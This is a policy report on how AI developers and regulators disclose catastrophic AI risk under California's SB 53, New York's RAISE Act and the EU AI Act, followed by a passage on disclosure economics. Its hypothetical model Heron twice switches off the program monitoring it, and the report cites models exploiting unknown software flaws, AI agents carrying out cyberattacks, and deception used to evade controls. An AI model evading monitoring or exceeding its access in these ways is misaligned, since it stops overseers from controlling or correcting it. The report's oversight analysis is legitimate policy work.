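# Disclosure of catastrophic and systemic AI risk by developers and governments

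## What disclosure of catastrophic AI risk means

Disclosure of catastrophic AI risk means that the companies building the most capable AI models, and the public bodies that test or supervise them, report what they know about the chance that a model will contribute to harm on a very large scale. Such harms include an epidemic from a pathogen that a model helped someone make, a cyberattack that no human directs, and a system that escapes its developer's control. Some of this reporting is published on company websites, and some goes to a government office in confidence. Most of it was voluntary for years, but California has required part of it since 1 January 2026 under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and the European Union has its own requirements under its AI Act.

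The people who write these reports know much more than their readers, who have few ways to check what the reports say.

### Who knows what

Frontier developers, the companies that train models above a legal computing threshold, hold most of the knowledge about these risks. Before release, a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities, for example by asking it to plan the production of a nerve agent or to break into a simulated computer network. Its staff then judge from the results how much the model would help an attacker and whether the safeguards are good enough. The results and the judgement are separate disclosures, because two readers can accept the same results and draw opposite conclusions from them. Developers also learn of incidents, often before anyone else. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should apply its new law, notes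 that models have already exploited software flaws that nobody knew of and entered outside databases without permission. Developers also know about their internal deployment, meaning their use of a model inside the company, often before or without a public release.

Many outside researchers buy access to released models and test them, but this gives only a partial picture. They test a model with its safeguards on, and they cannot test models the company has not released or see how its staff use them. Some tests also require rare expertise. For example, to judge whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous virus, a tester has to know what useful help would look like. The developer's own estimate of the danger exists only in internal documents and conversations.

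*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which academics wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, finds "systemic opacity" in key areas, including data acquisition, safety and security practices, pre-release testing, and the effects of models after release. It recommends legal protection (a safe harbor) for outside evaluators, so that they can examine models without depending on what developers choose to publish.

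Government testers get more access, though largely on the developers' terms. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, lists these agreements. An executive order that month left such access voluntary. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute does similar work. Once an institute has tested a model, it also has information the public lacks and must decide how much to publish.

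AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. None of the incidents that leading companies have recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts. Disclosure therefore consists mostly of test results, near misses and forecasts, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how probable the severe harms are. Outsiders will usually find it much harder to show that a company skewed a forecast than that it lied about an accident.

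### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

California and the EU use different terms for the harm they have in mind, and the terms cover different ground.

The Californian term is catastrophic risk. In SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model (developing, storing, using or deploying it) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

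- giving expert-level help in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets conditions on both the size of the harm and the kind of conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* is otherwise clear, but it lists the casualty figure next to the three kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough. A model that evades its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could foreseeably contribute to harm of the stated size.

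The definition excludes information that a person could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. The single-incident rule probably excludes more than any of these. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would cost $2 billion, but they would not meet the test unless they could be treated as one incident.

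The statute covers only developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The EU uses the term "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* bases its definition on the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that equal or surpass those of the most advanced models on record. The threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve. A risk is systemic if it is specific to such capabilities, can spread widely through the chain of businesses that build on a model, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable damage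 to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. In finance, "systemic risk" instead means the danger that the failure of one bank or market will bring down others.

The EU definition includes a computing threshold but no casualty figure. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The Commission can also designate other models of equivalent capability or impact. Even so, it said in 2025 that only "a handful of companies" developed such models. The bigger difference is in the harms covered, which in Europe can include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. CSIS concludes that the EU rules reach more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

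Neither definition sets a minimum probability. The AI Act describes risk in general as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and SB 53 requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". Before it reports anything, a developer must decide whether a chance of one in a thousand, or one in a million, is material, and two careful companies could decide differently.

### Three audiences

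Developers publish two main kinds of document for the public, the widest audience. A safety framework explains how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk across its models. A system card is released with a particular model and describes that model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. In California, a system card can serve as the transparency report that the law requires.

A regulator may receive confidential information that the public does not. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports of "critical safety incidents", the legal term for events that frontier developers must report to the state, and summaries of the risk from internal deployment. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. Providers must notify the European Commission when they develop a model with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

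Investors have a narrower interest in what could harm the company. A firm that sells securities to the public lists these dangers in the risk factors section of its filings. A disaster that kills members of the public is relevant there mainly because it could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so a filing can be adequate for shareholders but tell people who live near the laboratory very little. Securities law governs disclosure to investors, and SB 53 creates no duty toward them.

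A company can legally tell one audience about a risk without telling another. Whether it "disclosed" the risk depends on who was supposed to be told.

### Four ways of saying less

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the ways a developer can disclose less than it knows. Suppose a developer is about to release a model called Heron, and its internal file contains three findings. In a trial, beginners with Heron's help completed 14 of the 20 steps in making a dangerous pathogen, while beginners with only a search engine completed 6. The safety team concluded that Heron would probably be of real help to an amateur attacker. During four months of use by the company's engineers, Heron twice switched off a program that monitored it. The company is now writing Heron's system card.

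**Omission** is leaving out a risk, test result or event that the discloser knows of. The card doesn't mention the monitoring program, so a reader cannot tell whether Heron never did such a thing or the company left it out.

**Softening** is reporting a risk in words that make it seem smaller or less certain than the discloser's own assessment. For example, the team's "would probably be of real help" becomes "we cannot rule out that Heron offers some assistance". The new sentence is true, because anyone who thinks an outcome is probable also cannot rule it out, but most readers will infer a lower estimate than the team's. A company that honestly underrates a danger and reports its low estimate is mistaken, but it is not softening, because the report matches what the company believes.

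**Redaction** means removing specified parts of a document before publication. The card gives the trial's results, 14 steps against 6, but blacks out the pathogen's name and the steps themselves, and notes that publishing them would endanger the public. The reader knows that something is missing and roughly what it is. SB 53 permits redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, and requires developers to justify them. In Heron's case the company is very likely right, since the list of steps would help an attacker more than anybody else.

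**Delay** means disclosing information too late for readers to use it. Even if the card is complete and appears on the day of release, outsiders learn of the monitoring failures only after four months of internal deployment, when it is too late to object to that deployment.

Some of these practices are easier to detect than others. Readers can spot a delay from the dates and a redaction from the black bars. Omission and softening usually come to light only when someone can compare the card with the internal file, and in practice that person is an employee, an outside tester with good access, or an investigator. A count of known cases is therefore probably too low, and nobody can say by how much. Government bodies can also delay, redact, omit or soften findings when they publish their own evaluations, or decline to publish them.

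### From promise to law

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to publish transparency reports on what their systems could and could not do, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, by the privacy group EPIC, pointed out at the time that the announcement gave no method of holding the companies to that promise. In October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government on their training runs, the protection of their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their safety tests. The public had no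 right to see those reports. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies (20 by CSIS's count) signed further voluntary commitments that included publishing safety frameworks. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and Congress has not enacted a reporting duty to replace it.

Since then, the binding rules have come from US states and the EU. Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which drops the earlier bill's mandatory outside audits and relies on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that their requirements are similar but not identical to California's. The EU enacted its AI Act in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their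 market access and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). As of 1 December 2026, US federal bills that would require incident reports were still in draft (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Legislators have relied heavily on disclosure instead of limiting what companies may build. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this choice as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious danger. SB 53 is an attempt to resolve this dilemma by having companies produce the evidence for later policy. That can work only if the reports contain what the companies know and somebody understands them.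 The questions are therefore what developers and public bodies must report and to whom, whether they report it fully and plainly, and what the public understands from the reports.

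## What the laws require, and who gets to read the reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish documents about released models on their websites and to send reports about incidents and internal deployment to Cal OES. Much of what the law requires depends on its definitions.

### What a developer must publish

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply above those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model in internal use will evade the developer's oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once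 a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

Developers set their own thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A company that never used outside assessors could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessment by saying so.

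The duty to comply gives the framework some force, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, but it also gives the developer a reason to avoid precise promises. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that lets beginners complete more than half the steps in making a dangerous pathogen, and another promises to "apply proportionate safeguards". Releasing Heron, the hypothetical model with which beginners completed 14 of 20 steps, would clearly break the first promise, but it would be hard to show that it broke the second.

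A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report need only give the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

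The statute does not specify how much detail the "summaries" need, so Heron's developer could summarize its trial as "14 of 20 steps, against 6 with a search engine" or as "a measurable improvement over internet search".

A developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Use by the company's own staff does not count, nor does giving outsiders the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Heron's four months of internal use would therefore not have required a report.

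### What goes to the state in confidence

A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The committee reasoned that the most serious risks may emerge well before release. The Act does not list the tests a developer must run, so what Cal OES learns depends on what the developer has chosen to assess.

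The Act also requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, where this "results in death or bodily injury";
2. harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. a "loss of control of a frontier model" that kills or injures someone;
4. a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round the company's controls or monitoring, outside any test meant to draw out such behavior, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

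The first and third kinds require that someone be hurt. The second, on its most natural reading, requires harm on the scale the law uses to define catastrophic risk. Suppose a model with no human oversight carries out a cyberattack that injures nobody but costs hospitals $200 million, well below the $1 billion threshold. None of the three kinds would clearly cover it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as setting a "high bar" for reportable incidents, and reports that advocates of tougher regulation want a lower one.

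CalMatters leaves out the fourth kind, which requires no injury. It is the only category that covers a near miss, and its conditions are strict. Heron meets one condition because it switched off its monitoring program in ordinary use, not in a test. But if Heron did so openly, it may not have used "deceptive techniques". Even if it hid what it did, the developer is the first to decide whether the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it files nothing if it decides there is none.

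A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the committee, the developer must still report to Cal OES within the 15 days. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

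Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets residents request government documents. California's constitution requires legislators to justify such exemptions, and they argued that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

The attorney general and Cal OES may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The provision does not mention internal-use summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. These summaries probably have the fewest readers of any document SB 53 creates.

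Beginning on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report each year to the Legislature and the governor with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it need not cover internal-use summaries. There are so few frontier developers that even a short description of an incident could identify the company, so the first report may contain little beyond totals.

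### False statements, redactions and fines

SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about its management of that risk. The text does not limit this to official documents, so the ban seems to cover blog posts and interviews as well as system cards. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The law exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the situation, so an honest but careless claim can still violate it.

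Softened wording is easier to challenge under this ban than omission, because the ban applies to statements. Heron's card, for example, softened "would probably be of real help" to "we cannot rule out that Heron offers some assistance". The attorney general could argue that the sentence misleads. The company would reply that it is literally true and that scientists often write this way, and a court would have to decide whether the wording was reasonable. Leaving out the monitoring failures would violate the ban only if the omission made something else in the card misleading, such as a claim that monitoring worked throughout.

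A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years. The Act does not provide for officials to routinely check redactions. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies, according to the committee.

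Fines under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The fines apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine for those that don't.

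California can also use other laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its AI agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, and alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas largely with public material and redacted copies of external communications. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes the company's reply that it has "engaged—and will continue to engage—constructively" with Bonta's office. No court has tested the allegations yet, but they suggest that even a prosecutor with subpoenas may struggle to get more than a company wants to give.

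### What the drafters took out

Many of the gaps in SB 53 were not in earlier drafts. The committee's analysis, written for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the amendments that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, and three other business associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) reports that Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against the bill and said they preferred uniform federal rules.

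Three of the amendments bear directly on who learns what:

- Legislators narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. An earlier draft would have covered more near misses.
- They moved risk assessments for internally used models out of the public disclosure requirements. Cal OES now receives summaries in confidence.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

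They also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, added the good-faith exception to the ban on misleading statements, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. An earlier version would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final Act, the state's Department of Technology can only make annual recommendations to the Legislature for changing the definition.

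However, the final text counts more risks as catastrophic. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described the earlier bill's threshold as more than 100 deaths, and the final text uses 50 deaths or serious injuries. This change does little for incident reporting, since an incident that hurts more than 50 people would be hard to keep quiet anyway. The loss of near-miss reports matters more, because outsiders have few other ways to learn of near misses.

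### New York, Illinois and California's auditors

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline than California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. A company that discovers an incident affecting both states may therefore have to tell New York 12 days before it has to tell California. Fines under the New York law run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and issue yearly reports.

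Illinois's SB 315 adds audits of the kind California's legislators removed from SB 53. Under SB 53, a large developer states that it followed its framework, and the reader must take its word. An auditor with access to the internal file could compare it with the published disclosure, and might notice that the Heron team wrote "probably" where the card has "cannot rule out". The value of an audit depends on how much the auditor may see, who pays for the work, and whether anybody outside the company can read the findings.

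In 2026, California began building its own system of outside checks on AI, starting with the institutions. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two new laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations", which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to put both laws into effect sooner than planned.

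Auditors may find it hard to stay independent of the companies they audit. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told legislators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Registration can exclude unqualified auditors, but it does not remove this pressure while companies choose and pay their own auditors.

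### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (attempts to make a model misbehave), and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Finally, they must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

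The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these general duties into procedures. It is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it that summer, but a provider that does not follow it must show by other means that it complies with Article 55. A signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework and a "model report" for each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The model report contains the provider's risk assessment and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, so the AI Office sees much more of the reasoning than Cal OES does.

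The Code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company's control), ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The $200 million attack on hospitals, which might not meet California's definition, would very likely have to be reported in Europe if it affected people there.

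The European public receives less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material. California requires a public report for every release but gives its regulator little extra. The EU provides for a fuller report, but most of it stays between the company and the regulator, so European citizens have to rely on the AI Office to read it carefully and act.

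The AI Office has stronger powers than any California agency has under SB 53. The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model itself, demand that a provider reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

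The table compares the main reporting duties. The New York row describes the law that takes effect in January 2027.

| Duty | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework (large developers) | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Public | Full text, less redactions | $1 million per violation |
| California: transparency report (all frontier developers) | On or before release | Public | Basic facts; summaries of risk assessments from large developers | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
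| California: risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Cal OES | Nothing | $1 million per violation |
| California: critical safety incident (all frontier developers) | 15 days | Cal OES | Anonymized totals, from 2027 | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| California: incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority | Nothing at the time | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
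| New York: safety incident (large developers) | 72 hours | State of New York | Yearly report by a state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU: model report under the Code | Normally by market release | AI Office | A summary, where necessary | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breach of the AI Act |
| EU: serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, national authorities | Nothing by right | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

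### How far a government can compel disclosure

The First Amendment limits how far American legislators can go in requiring fuller reports, because it restricts the government's power to make people and companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, courts have usually upheld requirements to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service. They are much stricter when the government compels an opinion.

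California has lost important cases on this point. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered a state law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that the reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take positions on contested subjects. *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the same court decided a few weeks earlier, is even closer to SB 53. It concerned a duty to write reports on the risk that online services would expose children to harmful content. California argued that those reports would stay confidential, but the court was not persuaded that this exempted them from the First Amendment.

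A later dispute over climate disclosure suggests that courts may be more willing to let states require measurements than judgements about risk. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a California law that required companies with over $500 million in revenue to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. It let a companion law, which mostly requires measurements of greenhouse gas emissions, stand while the appeal continued. The court did not explain why it treated the two laws differently, so the ruling is only weak evidence for this distinction.

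SB 53 requires developers to disclose facts, such as release dates and test results, as well as assessments of catastrophic risk, which are forecasts on which experts disagree. California's best defense is probably that the Act lets each developer choose its own thresholds and words, whereas the social media law imposed the state's categories. That freedom also makes the reports hard to compare. A law that required every developer to state the probability that its model will contribute to a catastrophe would give readers the number they most lack, but it would be much more vulnerable to a challenge under *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*.

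Federal politicians have tried to stop state AI laws altogether. A 2025 budget bill in Congress would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*). That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up an "AI Litigation Task Force" to challenge state AI laws (The Signal, 2026, *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse*). The order's stated reason was that excessive state rules hold back American industry. Some investors agree. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found parts of SB 53 thoughtful but wrote, in a post quoted by The San Francisco Standard, that its "biggest danger" was the precedent for more states to lead in place of Congress.

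An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but it cannot repeal a state statute. Overriding one would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and Congress had passed no such law by the start of December 2026. SB 53 defers to federal authority in three places. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Cal OES may also designate federal incident-reporting rules that developers can follow instead, if those rules are at least as strict. The federal rules need not require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports from developers who follow them, even with SB 53 still in force.

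The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. The accord is nonbinding, according to NPR, so a signatory that ignores it breaks no law, much as with the White House commitments of 2023. Some members of Congress have proposed making independent security audits compulsory for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

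### Trust first, verification later

Critics of SB 53 commonly complain that nobody checks what developers report. The developer chooses the thresholds, runs the tests, decides whether an incident qualifies and writes the summary. Newsom, who signed the law, has in effect accepted the complaint. His administration now recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards and that outsiders verify compliance.

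Other people worry that mandatory reporting will turn into box-ticking. A company can complete the basic transparency report in an afternoon without thinking about danger. The Assembly committee saw a related problem in voluntary system cards, which vary so much in depth that some models can look safer than others because of how their developers report. A standard form would make the cards easier to compare, but it would also encourage companies to do no more than fill it in. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 for avoiding rigid technical requirements and leaving room for experiment. On this view, the looseness that troubles the first group of critics keeps the law useful while the science is changing.

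In a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues reply to both camps with "trust but verify", a phrase they take from Bommasani and colleagues. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and publish the evidence behind them. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues consider many practical questions still open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

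This order of work is sensible, but SB 53 mostly provides for the first half. It gives Cal OES reports to read but no power of its own to test a model. The Carnegie report concedes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Its contributors know the subject from both government and industry, which readers may count for or against the report. By publication, one member of the writing group had moved to Cal OES, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves.

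California may soon add to its AI safety laws. On 18 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, Newsom ordered a review of those laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists what he wanted considered, including placing outside evaluators inside the companies and defining critical safety incidents to cover that kind of loss of control. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented its recommendations two days later.

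California's proposals would give developers 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and a wider range of incidents would count. The deadline for imminent catastrophic risks would be 24 hours, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Licensed verifiers would assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state might also assign evaluators to companies, which would partly address Saurous's point about soft pressure. In an emergency, officials could order a developer to shut a model down.

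None of this is law yet. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reported in late November that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation that he wanted passed before he left office. On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before any bill passed. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, thought Newsom's successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, was more likely to call a special session, since a new Legislature takes office on 7 December. Becerra has promised to put independent verification and "full incident reporting" into law. Until he and the Legislature do so, the 15-day deadline and the four narrow categories of incident remain in force.

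## Why a developer or an agency may say less than it knows: the theory

In the early 1980s economists showed that, under certain conditions, a company will disclose everything it knows about its product even if no law requires it to. Those conditions mostly don't hold for AI, and the reasons help explain why developers and agencies withhold some of what they know. If the conditions did hold, much of SB 53 would be unnecessary.

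### Why silence can give a company away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a monopolist who sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, buyers can count them afterwards, and the seller cannot lie. If he says "at least six", the box must hold exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, the box must be empty. Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what he says, so he does best by stating the true number, a result economists call unravelling.

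The same reasoning applies to a developer whose model carries a risk *r* between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The developer knows *r* and can publish it or stay silent, but cannot lie. Customers and investors value the developer at 100 minus the risk they believe the model carries.

Suppose at first nobody publishes. Outsiders assume the average risk, 50, and value every developer at 50. A developer with a risk of 30 can raise its value to 70 by publishing, and every other developer with a risk below 50 also gains by publishing. Once they have all published, the remaining developers have an average risk of 75 and are valued at 25, so those with risks between 50 and 75 publish as well. The average risk among the rest rises to 87.5, and more of them publish. This continues until only a developer with a risk of exactly 100 has nothing to gain by publishing.

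Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result without tying it to a particular product, and suggested that it could also describe a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator. His result requires readers to be extremely skeptical and able to tell when someone is withholding information. Disclosure must also cost nothing and be truthful. A ban on false statements, like the one in SB 53, helps with truthfulness. Grossman concluded that when disclosure costs nothing, a law against lying is enough and a duty to disclose adds nothing. But he urged "extreme caution" in applying this conclusion where disclosure is costly.

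### When publishing has a cost

Publishing information about a risk can harm an AI developer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, notes that test results on capabilities help sell a model, while results on risks may invite lawsuits. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that details of safeguards and how they are tested could expose weaknesses to attackers. Competitors may also learn from what a developer publishes.

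Robert Verrecchia added such a cost to the theory in 1983. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out a simplified version. (In the original, as Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, shows, investors also mark a company down for uncertainty.) Suppose that publishing costs our developer 10 points of value. Developers with low risks still publish, and those above some threshold *t* stay silent. The silent ones then have an average risk of (*t* + 100)/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

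100 − *t* − 10 = 100 − (*t* + 100)/2

*t* + 10 = (*t* + 100)/2

*t* = 80

One developer in five stays silent. Outsiders assume that each silent developer has a risk of 90, which is right on average, but they cannot tell a developer with a risk of 81 from one with a risk of 99. Developers stay silent when their risk is above a threshold, which equals 100 minus twice the cost of disclosure, so half stay silent at a cost of 25 and all do at a cost of 50.

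Smith mentions a common criticism of this model, that it assumes the cost of disclosure is the same for everyone. For AI, the cost probably rises with the danger, since a recipe for a worse weapon is more useful to an attacker. Suppose the cost is a fifth of the risk, so that the average cost across all developers is still 10. The threshold then falls from 80 to about 71, and developers with fairly dangerous models, those with risks between about 71 and 80, also stay silent.

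Developers as a group also lose by publishing. Outsiders' beliefs are right on average whether or not companies publish, so disclosure moves value from risky developers to safe ones without adding any. In the example with a disclosure cost of 10, four fifths of developers publish, which leaves the average developer 8 points worse off than if all had agreed to say nothing. Developers can therefore share an interest in silence even though the safest of them would each choose to publish. The public's interest is different because it can use the information to protect itself.

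### Passing for untested

Unravelling also fails if outsiders don't know whether a developer has anything to disclose. The economist Ronald Dye studied this problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which examines why managers withhold information even when competitors couldn't use it.

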